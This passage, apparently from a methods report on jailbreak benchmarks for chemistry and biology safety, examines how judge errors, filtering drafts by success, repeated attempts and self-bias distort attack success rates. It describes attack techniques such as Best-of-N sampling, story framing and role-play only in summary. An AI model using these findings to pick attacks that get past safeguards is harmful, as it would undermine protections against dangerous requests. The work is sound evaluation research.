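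A judge's error rate can depend on which model is being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harmful compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add strings of gibberish to the prompt, and the target may then produce a confused reply that the judge counts as a successful attack.

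False alarms inflate the ASR most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. Out of 1,000 replies, 20 are real successes, and the judge finds 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 failures. The reported ASR is 11.6%, almost six times the true rate, even though the judge is right about 90% of the replies. A true rate of 2% is realistic for recent models, since Lee and colleagues measured that rate for direct chemistry requests to GPT-5.2.

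### Correcting the score

A builder who knows both error rates can rearrange the equation to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the last example, this gives (0.116 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.02, which is the true success rate. In practice the builder has only estimates of the two rates. Suppose the 10% FPR comes from a test in which the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 100 attacks that experts had labelled as failed. With a sample that small, the real FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.4%. At 5.5% the formula gives a true success rate of 7.2%, and at anything above 11.6% it gives a negative number, which is impossible. So the builder can't tell from the corrected rate whether attacks on this model almost never work or work one time in 14.

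The formula also becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the builder divides by 0.1, so a three-point sampling error in the ASR becomes a 30-point error in the corrected rate. If the two rates are equal, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, and no correction is possible.

### Judges that did little better than guessing

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports that some widely used judges are close to that point. The researchers tried 100 harmful requests from *HarmBench* on four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using five attack methods. People then graded about 6,600 of the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted grades of 3 and above as harmful.

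They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and *HarmBench*'s own classifier. Half of the 2,746 replies tested were harmful for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. On replies to plain requests, the *HarmBench* classifier scored 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Choosing a better cut-off would not have helped much. On Llama's replies, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

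Asking several judges and trusting them when they agree seems an obvious remedy. To test it, the researchers measured agreement on each reply with the formula:

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that call the reply harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and a tie scores 0. On several of the 100 requests, almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

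The judges also tended to fail on the same replies. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on replies that the other three all got wrong. A panel of similar judges can therefore agree on a wrong grade, and averaging the judges' scores did not clearly bring them closer to the human grades.

These mistakes changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a prompt, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed, so the corrected figures are probably somewhat low.

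### What the coin-flip result leaves out

The near-chance accuracy applies only to difficult replies. Before any labelling, the researchers ran a fifth judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, and kept only the replies it flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to grade. A judge that gets 800 plain refusals right and guesses on 200 difficult replies would still be 90% accurate overall, so the result doesn't contradict studies that report high accuracy on ordinary mixtures of replies. The filter also makes it impossible to tell how many real successes StrongREJECT missed.

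The March version has inconsistent figures too. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in one place and 6,442 in another, and it describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the set, although they are 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, which would mean that people judged nearly four in five of the replies flagged by StrongREJECT to be harmless.

All four tested judges date from 2024, and the *HarmBench* classifier is built on a Llama 2 model. Newer judges might do better, and several 2026 studies have tested some.

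### Tests of newer judges

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six grading methods on replies that people had already labelled. Mu ran the five methods that need a general language model on a version of Qwen3.8-27B. On the first set of 400 replies, JADES did best, with 92.3% accuracy and a false positive rate of 5.8%. The old *HarmBench* classifier reached 88.3% accuracy, far above its results in the March study.

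One reason for the difference is that the 400 replies include refusals. Mu's second set, of 330 replies, has none, and the classifier still came third there. But only 73 of those 330 replies were real successes, so a judge that called every attack a failure would have been 78% accurate. All 330 also came from one target, GPT-4o mini, and the classifier may be more accurate on that model's replies than on those from small open models under heavy attack.

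*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) provides a stronger test of current models. Eight models labelled the same 900 replies from an open Qwen model as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled compliance ranged from 1.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 24.8% for gpt-oss-20b, with Claude Opus 5 at 22.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 16.9%.

On a second set of 900 replies, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label as Gemini 78% of the time but labelled none of them as compliance. Gemini had labelled 72% of the set as refusals, so a judge could agree with it on most replies just by recognising refusals. Llama labelled most of the compliant replies as evasions, especially when the harmful content appeared inside a story or a historical account.

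These small judges undercounted successful attacks, while the judges in the March study overcounted them. Readers therefore can't correct for judge error by lowering every published ASR.

Excluding the three small judges that failed in this way reduced the disagreement, but the highest compliance rate was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest across four sets of replies. Bin Safi also asked volunteers to label samples from two of the sets. After weighting, the volunteers' labels gave compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% from Gemini on the same replies. The samples were small and the volunteers were not subject experts, so these figures suggest only that Gemini labelled too few replies as compliant.

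Judges trained for safety also disagree with each other. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent ones, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the target models.

The most favourable result for a recent general model comes from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator graded 185 replies for unsafe compliance, and their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa:

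kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is more informative than simple agreement when successes are rare. On another 250 replies, Claude and GPT-4o agreed 95.2% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.67 because both flagged so few replies that they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. The human comparison is encouraging, although it rests on one person's labels.

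### A judge for chemistry and biology requests

The test closest to a science benchmark is in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI. The report describes attacks on commercial models in chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear risks, explosives and computer security. GPT-5.4-mini graded each reply three times, for compliance, relevance to the request, and how much of a list of harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores passed their cut-offs.

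The team's labels for 600 replies matched the judge's verdicts 89.0% of the time. The judge missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and about a third of those in biology. Its false positive rate was much lower, at 2.3% overall, and was highest in chemistry, at 7.6%. Before calculating these figures, the team rechecked the replies where its labels and the judge's verdicts differed. Rechecking only those replies can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it, so 89.0% is probably slightly too high.

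Putting these error rates straight into the correction formula would be a mistake. In the biology sample, the judge detected 40 of 61 real successes and had no false positives. At those rates, an attack that worked on every biology request would get a measured ASR of about 66%. But the same report lists ten attacks that scored at least 75% on biology requests to Grok 4.3, so the judge probably misses a smaller share of successes when an attack is strong.

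The way the team chose the replies may also explain this. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it picked equal numbers of replies that the judge had called successes and failures. In a run where the judge calls most replies successes, the successes it misses would make up a smaller share of all replies than in this sample. Error rates from a labelled sample apply to a new set of replies only if the sample resembles that set or the builder reweights the sample to match.

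### Willing to help, and right about the science

The human labels in these studies mostly record whether a model complied. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could mark instructions as harmful even if following them would fail. Timm and colleagues' labellers were experienced in attacking models but not scientists. They judged whether a technical reply was specific enough for an expert to check, but nobody checked it. Bin Safi also did not test whether the compliant replies would work.

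Suppose the quiz helper gives the wrong answer, zinc. It has gone against the school's instructions, but the pupil has learned nothing useful. A science benchmark should therefore report both compliance, which measures how well a model's safeguards held, and technical accuracy, which measures how much an attacker gained. A model that complies but gets the chemistry wrong still has weak safeguards, and its successor may get the chemistry right. A reply full of warnings could also contain the one correct detail that the attacker lacked. If a judge combines the two measures into one score, a low number could mean either good safeguards or poor knowledge.

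Accuracy is probably the harder of the two for a model to grade. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are better at identifying explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Chemistry seems more like finance, because a dangerous procedure and a useless one can use almost the same words.

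### Model judges compared with experts

Few studies have asked scientists to check a grading model's scores on dangerous subjects. The most direct comparison is in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing models on chemical and biological risks. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations for how well the target model resisted an attacker, and 50 single replies for how harmful they were. The experts did not see which model had written each reply or what score the grading model, GPT-4o-mini, had given it.

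The judge put the conversations and replies in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harm. But its scores were too high, by 23.8 points out of 100 for resistance and 18.4 for harm. These errors made the target models look safer on resistance and more dangerous on harm.

Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the judge's resistance scores, because they were about 17 points too high for conversations it labeled safe but 40 points too high for those it labeled unsafe. One expert's resistance scores averaged about 11 points below those of the other two, although the experts' overall agreement was high. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was an old and small model by September 2026, and a current model might do considerably better.

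Results on less dangerous material are more encouraging. *LabCompiler* (2026) tests models on laboratory protocols, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) on experiment planning, and *SecRespond* (2026) on responding to computer break-ins. *PRBench* (2025) tests professional reasoning with detailed rubrics written by experts.

| Work | People who checked the judge | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| *LabCompiler* | Eight biology experts, two for each reply | Average scores differed by less than 2 points |
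| *Beyond Accuracy* | Two researchers with chemistry expertise | Correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 for each model's average, 0.59 and 0.72 for single answers |
| *SecRespond* | One security expert | Correlation of 0.96 |
| *PRBench* | Two experts | Kappa of about 0.60 for the two best judges, compared with 0.59 between the experts |

The *Beyond Accuracy* figures suggest that the judge's average scores can look accurate because its mistakes cancel out. But the two chemistry researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on single answers (0.65), so the judge did about as well as a second expert would have. A benchmark builder can trust such a judge more for a model's overall score than for deciding whether one draft item succeeded.

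None of these four projects involved jailbreaks. The models attempted ordinary technical work, and their replies had none of the fictional settings or distorted text that attacks can produce. The results are good evidence that a model with a clear rubric can grade scientific work, but much weaker evidence that it can grade replies to attacks.

### Better instructions for the judge

Mu's comparison suggests that detailed grading instructions help considerably. Five of the six methods ran on the same model, so the differences among those five came mainly from the grading procedure. JADES, the most accurate, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. JailbreakBench's method, which uses a single overall verdict, was among the weakest. On the set without refusals, only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real.

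The same approach would suit Draft 37, the invented item about hiding failed measurements. The judge could receive the full list of measurements and check whether the paragraph omits the failed ones and whether it tells readers that some are missing. Both checks are much easier than deciding whether the paragraph is "harmful".

The quality of a rubric depends on who writes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an example in which two microbiologists write the rubric, two others check it, and the team drops any question they disagree on. The standard also calls for developers to state the qualifications of human graders.

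Timm and colleagues used a cheaper method. They collected ten answers to each request from a jailbroken DeepSeek model and had the same model turn them into a rubric of expected content. This is practical for 360 requests, but if the answers share a scientific mistake, it becomes part of the rubric, and a reply that repeats it can gain credit. A correct reply that takes a different approach can also lose credit.

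Rubrics also need rules for borderline cases, which the builder should set before seeing the scores. In Bin Safi's study, some replies to requests about stealing card data explained how to protect it instead. Counting these replies as evasions rather than refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points under Claude Opus 5's grading. Together with two other decisions made after labelling, this change raised the share by 16.3 points but barely affected the compliance rate.

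### Letting software check the facts

Ordinary software can replace the model judge where an answer has a definite form. *ChEmREF* (2025), a test of readiness for chemical emergencies, scores chemical representations by exact or partial match and checks multiple-choice answers against a key. Its longer answers still need a model judge, and a certified emergency responder reviewed 96 of them. In an agent benchmark, software can check whether the agent submitted a forbidden job or exceeded an instrument's limit, as with the simulated instruments in *SafeScientist*.

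Software makes mistakes too when its rule doesn't measure harm well. A phrase search in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* labelled fewer than 1% of replies as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A program can check whether a compound's name matches its formula, but not whether a paragraph would mislead a reader.

### Deciding which replies experts should read

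Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and, where relevant, each attack method. For a safe target, experts labeling a random sample would spend most of their time on failed attacks. If 2% of attacks truly succeed, 500 random replies would contain only about ten successes, too few to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) well.

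It is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged replies separately. If p is the share of flagged replies that experts confirm as successes, and m is the share of unflagged replies that turn out to be successes after all, then:

a = ASR × p + (1 − ASR) × m

The first part is the precision correction from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and the second adds back the missed successes. This version does not require dividing by a small number.

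In the earlier example, the judge flagged 116 of 1,000 replies. Suppose experts read all 116 and confirm 18 as successes, then read 200 of the 884 unflagged replies and find none. Up to about 1.5% of the unflagged replies, or about 13, could still be successes. The true rate is therefore probably between 1.8% and 3.1%, a much narrower range than the first correction gave.

Most of the 200 unflagged replies would be refusals, which take seconds to read. The 116 flagged replies could take more than 300 hours, at the 2.7 hours that Li and colleagues' experts spent on each answer. Reading a random 40 of them would take about 108 hours at that rate, and should take much less if the experts gave a yes-or-no verdict instead of a full rating. If they confirmed six of the 40, the flagged replies would contribute between 0.8 and 3.4 points to the true rate.

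Expert labels can also be used to correct the judge's scores. Jin and colleagues used expert labels to rescale the judge's harm scores without changing their order. The 12 target models' average scores fell from 69–78 to 52–56, and the models' ranking stayed almost the same. But 50 labeled replies is only about four per model, too few to show whether the judge is biased for or against any one model.

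### When the judge can't grade an item

Some faults are visible without expert labels. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many times a judge used each label, which takes almost no work. A judge that labels 180 of 900 replies as evasions and none as compliance needs a closer look.

If a benchmark's builders know that a judge can't handle certain replies, leaving those replies out is better than publishing a meaningless score. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) dropped one of its 12 attacks from the results for this reason. The paper also reports that its judges tended to call safe replies unsafe. Three of the eight target models seemed safer under attack than without it, and the paper lists the judges' behaviour among the possible causes.

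*A Coin Flip for Safety* dropped the requests that were hard to grade, keeping the 41 out of 100 that its judges graded most accurately. This raised average accuracy to 70%, but three in ten verdicts were still wrong, and the smaller set favours obvious harms. In a science benchmark, the discarded items would often be those whose danger depends on a technical detail, so specialists should grade them by hand.

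## What does a score mean when items are kept because they succeed?

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate (ASR) can mislead if the builder chose the items because they succeeded. The Argonne design would select drafts this way, and *SoSBench* did something similar when it rewrote its prompts. This filtering favours both stronger drafts and drafts that were lucky when the builder tested them.

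### Drafts that were only lucky

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 equally strong drafts, each of which succeeds 20% of the time on a development model. The builder runs every draft five times, independently, and keeps those that succeed at least three times. The chance of exactly k successes is:

C(5, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁻ᵏ

Here C(5, k) is the number of ways to arrange k successes among five runs.

| Successes in five runs | Chance | Expected number of drafts |
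|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.12% | 51.2 |
| 4 | 0.64% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.3 |

About 58 drafts pass the filter, and they succeeded in 62% of their development runs. Filtering doesn't change the drafts, so each still succeeds 20% of the time in a fresh run. A builder who publishes the 62% overstates the drafts' strength about threefold.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies it in systems that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and select among the versions. The paper measures the inflation by subtracting the score on 600 held-out questions from the score on the questions used for selection. A benchmark builder can do a similar check by rerunning the surviving drafts. Running 58 drafts five more times each would take only 290 attempts and produce about 58 successes, or 20%.

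Real drafts differ in strength, so a filter usually favors the stronger ones. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 drafts succeed 10% of the time and the other 200 succeed 60% of the time, for the same overall average of 20%. The same rule keeps about 7 weak drafts and 137 strong ones. The kept drafts succeeded in 72% of their development runs and would succeed in 58% of fresh ones. The filter raised the real success rate from 20% to 58%, and luck accounts for the other 14 points in the development figure.

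If the builder instead requires five successes out of five, only about 16 drafts qualify. By definition, these succeed in 100% of development runs, but the rate falls to 60% in fresh runs, which is hardly better than under the looser rule.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), a Qualcomm study, shows how much an acceptance rule can change a published score. The researchers used four attack methods to find prompts that worked on five open models, then had a judge grade each accepted prompt up to ten more times. When acceptance required only one success, the share of prompts that passed all ten gradings was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed one. The share that later passed all ten rose by 12 to 30 points when acceptance required ten successes in a row.

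The first of these drops came entirely from randomness in the judge, and it disappeared when the researchers set the judge to give consistent verdicts. They call the single-grading score inflated, which is a little too strong. A reply that the judge flags 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of being flagged ten times in a row, so the lower score isn't necessarily closer to the truth. The paper gives the size of its evaluation set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Even so, readers can't directly compare ASRs from papers with different acceptance rules.

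### Drafts that are really stronger

To find out whether the selected items are actually strong, researchers have to test them on models that weren't used to choose them. Those models produce new replies, so lucky runs during development can't raise the scores.

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University took 200 seed goals from *HarmBench* and ran four existing attack methods against four development models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then used several different methods to select 500 prompts from the resulting large pool of attack prompts, and tested each selection on ten other models.

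Prompts selected at random had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 53.1%. Those selected because they had worked on the most development models averaged 81.8%. This is good evidence that the draft prompts really differed in strength and that their strength carried over to other models.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two compromises. The goal-balanced method goes through the seed goals in turn, each time choosing the prompt that works on the most development models not yet beaten on that goal. The combined method takes the best prompt for each goal, then chooses the rest by success alone.

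They used four measures to compare the resulting benchmarks:

| Selection method | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| By success | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Goal-balanced | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 100% |

Effectiveness is the average ASR across the ten models. Coverage is the share of seed goals that have at least one prompt in the benchmark. Versatility is the share of all seed goals for which at least one prompt succeeds against a given model, averaged over the models.

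Selecting prompts by success raised the ASR by almost 29 points but barely changed versatility, meaning that the selected prompts exposed weaknesses on hardly any more of the seed goals. Selection also left 45 of the 200 goals without a prompt, presumably those on which attacks had most often failed. In a science benchmark, these could be the hazards that developers guard most carefully, which a laboratory would especially want to test. The goal-balanced method seems much better for that purpose, although its ASR is lower.

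### Strong items can make models look alike

To calculate separability, Zhang and colleagues estimated a 95% confidence interval for each model's ASR by repeatedly redrawing the benchmark's items at random, then counted the pairs of models whose intervals did not overlap. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the benchmark selected by success distinguished 32, and the goal-balanced one distinguished 38.

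An item that works on every model doesn't show which model is safer. In the set selected by success, one model with an added defence had an ASR of only 7%, so the other nine must have averaged about 90%. That left little room for differences among them.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness and separability, and say that the goal-balanced method separates models best. But random selection distinguished 39 pairs, more than any of the three methods that used development results, so filtering gave no advantage in telling these ten models apart. The trade-off also did not appear in a second experiment with multi-turn attacks, where the goal-balanced set had both lower ASR (64.0% against 77.5%) and lower separability (62.2% against 71.1%) than the set selected by success.

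Separability as defined here is also strict, because two models' intervals can overlap slightly even when the models reliably differ. All the models answer the same items, so comparing their results item by item would probably distinguish more pairs. High separability does not mean that the ranking is correct, since judge errors can also separate models.

Filtering is more useful when attacks rarely work. Suppose two models fail on 1% and 2% of unfiltered drafts. With 500 drafts, that is about 5 failures against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a filter keeps drafts on which the same models fail 20% and 40% of the time, 500 of those drafts would produce about 100 failures against 200, a difference too large to be due to chance.

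Today's leading models are probably closer to this situation than the ones Zhang and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and o1. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison of selection methods on models from 2026. The 81.8% is therefore out of date as a measure of how vulnerable models are, and a repeat might show that filtering now improves separability.

### Why the score doesn't predict failures in use

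A filtered ASR doesn't estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, because users' prompts haven't been selected to defeat models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Two of those earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refuse less often than GPT-6 Astra on this set. OpenAI calls this expected and warns that the results don't represent performance on real traffic.

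*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that once made a model misbehave. The researchers used them to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common in real use after the release of a new GPT-5-series model. For categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions had the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance.

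They instead took a random sample of recent conversations and replaced the old model's next reply with one written by the new model. This predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time for the same kinds of content. It was less reliable for exact rates. One form of cheating was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted, at 35.2 instead of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. Across all 20 categories, the method did no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

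A laboratory that keeps records of how its scientists use an assistant could use the same approach. It would learn mostly about ordinary failures, though, because few of those conversations would contain deliberate attacks. A filtered benchmark is more useful for judging how a model would perform against an attacker.

### Deciding what to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should define the rate they want to estimate before they compare two ASRs. In their framework, this definition has three parts:

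| Part | What the researchers decide | In the quiz example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Which harmful requests matter, and how much weight each one gets | Getting the answer to tomorrow's quiz |
| Success criterion | Which replies count as harmful | Naming copper or giving it away with a hint |
| Conditions | What the attacker knows and can do | A pupil with one message and no access to the school's files |

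The researchers also have to decide how to combine several attempts at the same goal into one result before they can ask whether two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable. The two rates must represent the same thing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and the items and judge must measure those rates accurately, which is measurement validity.

The paper compares this with a medical trial. If doctors compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, the new drug may look better simply because its patients had less time to die, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix that.

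A success filter changes the goals in the definition by removing those on which every draft failed, and it changes the conditions by letting the attacker practise. An attacker could plausibly try 1,000 drafts on freely available models and send only the best ones to a laboratory's assistant. A filtered ASR can reasonably estimate that attacker's success rate, provided the builder describes the practice stage. However, two benchmarks with acceptance thresholds of 50% and 80% represent attackers who practised to different standards, so their ASRs measure different things.

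### When any success counts

The number of attempts can matter more than the filter. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival method. The study's own method collected 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 model settings, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as harmful. The rival method got one reply per request.

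If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² = 0.98

Counting any success therefore turns a 1% chance into a 98% chance without making the attack any better.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose considerably as the settings made the replies more random. In another test, they sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. The researchers had questioned whether these 160 requests were harmful, so the result is better evidence of the effect of repetition than of danger.

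The simple formula assumes that every item has the same chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead gives each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. A beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and two parameters, α and β, set its shape. Researchers can fit these parameters to the results of a few attempts per request and then estimate the ASR for many attempts.

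For example, with α = 1 and β = 4, the average chance of success is 20%, most items succeed rarely, and a few succeed often. The expected ASR after N attempts is N / (N + 4). The table compares this case with two extremes that have the same average.

| How the items vary | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| Most succeed rarely, a few often | 20% | 71% | 96% |
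| One in five always succeeds, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% |

These three benchmarks have the same single-attempt ASR, although they imply very different risks from an attacker who keeps trying. Filtering also changes how success rates vary across items, because it removes many of the items that rarely succeed. A curve fitted to the items that were kept therefore wouldn't describe the original drafts.

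In a more recent test of repetition, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded with one attempt each, but with 100 attempts each, a Qwen3 judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand found about 42%. A search for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent replies as successes. Some of the successes the Qwen3 judge found may be mistakes, but the manual check suggests many were real.

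Nguyen and colleagues also show that the number of attempts can change which attack looks better. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewords requests succeeded on 64% of them, while one that hides requests in a story succeeded on 32%. But the rewording attack could collect up to 25 replies per request, and the story attack only one. When both were limited to five replies per request, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. The researchers had also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on replies may explain only part of the reversal. They ran the full experiment only once, on small models.

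Plain requests should get as many attempts as the attacks, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Maple and colleagues already test each seed prompt plainly before turning it into an attack. If an attack succeeds on 60% of seed goals within ten attempts, and plain requests succeed on 45% of the same goals with the same limit, the attack's wording has added only 15 percentage points.

### Comparisons a filtered benchmark can support

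The fairest use of a filtered benchmark is to compare two models that played no part in building it, using the same items, number of attempts and judge for both. The model with the lower ASR is then better at resisting the attacks in the set, but it may not be better at resisting attacks in general.

Suppose half of a pool of drafts use role-play and the other half hide the request in technical language. Model A fails on 10% of the role-play drafts and 40% of the technical ones. Model B fails on 30% and 10%, respectively. Across the whole pool, Model A's ASR is 25% and Model B's is 20%, so Model B looks safer. If the development models are especially weak against role-play, the filter might produce a benchmark that is 90% role-play. Model A's ASR would then be 13% and Model B's 28%, which reverses the ranking. Reporting each attack type separately would reveal this, and so would testing both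 models on a random sample of unfiltered drafts.

| Comparison | Does a filtered benchmark support it? |
|---|---|
| Two new models on the same items | Yes, for the kinds of attack in the set |
| One model with and without a safeguard | Yes, if nobody tuned the safeguard on these items |
| One model's results in chemistry and biology | Only if the items in both fields are equally difficult |
| Scores from benchmarks with different acceptance rules | No |
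| A development model and a new model | No, because the first model's failures helped choose the items |
| The benchmark score and the failure rate in daily use | No |

Scores on a science benchmark are hard to compare between fields because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, researchers have no established way to make prompts equally difficult across areas of risk. Keeping only the prompts that succeed may make the problem worse. If developers guard biology more carefully than chemistry, only a few unusually strong biology drafts will pass the same threshold, and a model could look equally weak in both fields.

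Builders can prevent most of these misreadings by publishing how they chose the items. Monteuuis and colleagues ask for three details: how many successes acceptance requires, how many gradings the final test requires, and how random the judge's verdicts are. Builders should also name the development models, say how many drafts each seed goal started and finished with, and give the ASR for a random sample of the original drafts.

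For the final scores, ASR at several attempt limits, such as 1, 10 and 100, is more informative than a single figure. OpenAI does something similar for its multi-turn attacks on GPT-6 Astra, crediting the model at a limit of n only if it withstands all n attempts.

The most useful addition would be the kept drafts' success rate in fresh runs on the development models. In the first example, the builder would report keeping 58 of 1,000 drafts, with a success rate of 62% during selection and about 20% in fresh runs. If the random sample of original drafts also scored about 20%, readers could see that the kept drafts were no better than the rest and had passed the filter by luck.

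## Does the benchmark tilt the ranking of the models used to build it?

A filtered benchmark compares models most fairly when none of them helped build it. This can be hard to arrange because only a few companies make models that can write and grade good science items, and a laboratory often wants to compare those same companies' models.

Helping to build the benchmark can bias a model's score in either direction. The model may look safer than it is on items it wrote or replies it graded, which is called self-bias. A model that drafts were tested on during development may look less safe than it is, because the builder kept the drafts that exploited its particular weaknesses. The two effects can cancel out in a model used in both ways, but related models may share only one of them.

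### Models that rank themselves first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured self-bias mainly in machine translation. The researchers, from Google and ETH Zurich, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language direction, such as Bemba to English. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. The researchers turned the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined self-bias as:

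bias(Mᵢ) = θ(Mᵢ, Mᵢ) − [1 / (|M| − 1)] × Σ θ(Mᵢ, Mₒ)

Here θ(Mᵢ, Mₒ) is the average rank of model Mᵢ on the benchmark that model Mₒ made, |M| is the number of models, and the sum runs over the other models. A negative result means a model ranks better on its own benchmark than on those the other models made. The table gives average ranks for translation into English from four languages.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
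|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude came last on the other two, and its bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = −0.55. The biases for GPT and Gemini are −0.29 and −0.26.

The formula measures disagreement with the other models, which may also be biased. When GPT's benchmark favours GPT, it places Claude and Gemini lower, which makes their self-bias look larger. With only three models, the figures probably overstate how much each one favours itself. Still, someone choosing a translator would clearly get a different winner from each benchmark.

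### Writing compared with grading

To isolate the effect of writing, the researchers replaced the grader with MetricX-QE, a translation metric unrelated to the three models. In a separate test, the models graded translations of human-written texts.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
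| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Doing both jobs produced significantly more bias than writing alone for all three models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but the last row makes this less certain because grading alone produced more bias than both jobs together for Gemini and GPT. The human-written texts were different, so the rows aren't directly comparable. It is safer to conclude that an independent judge reduces self-bias but may not remove it.

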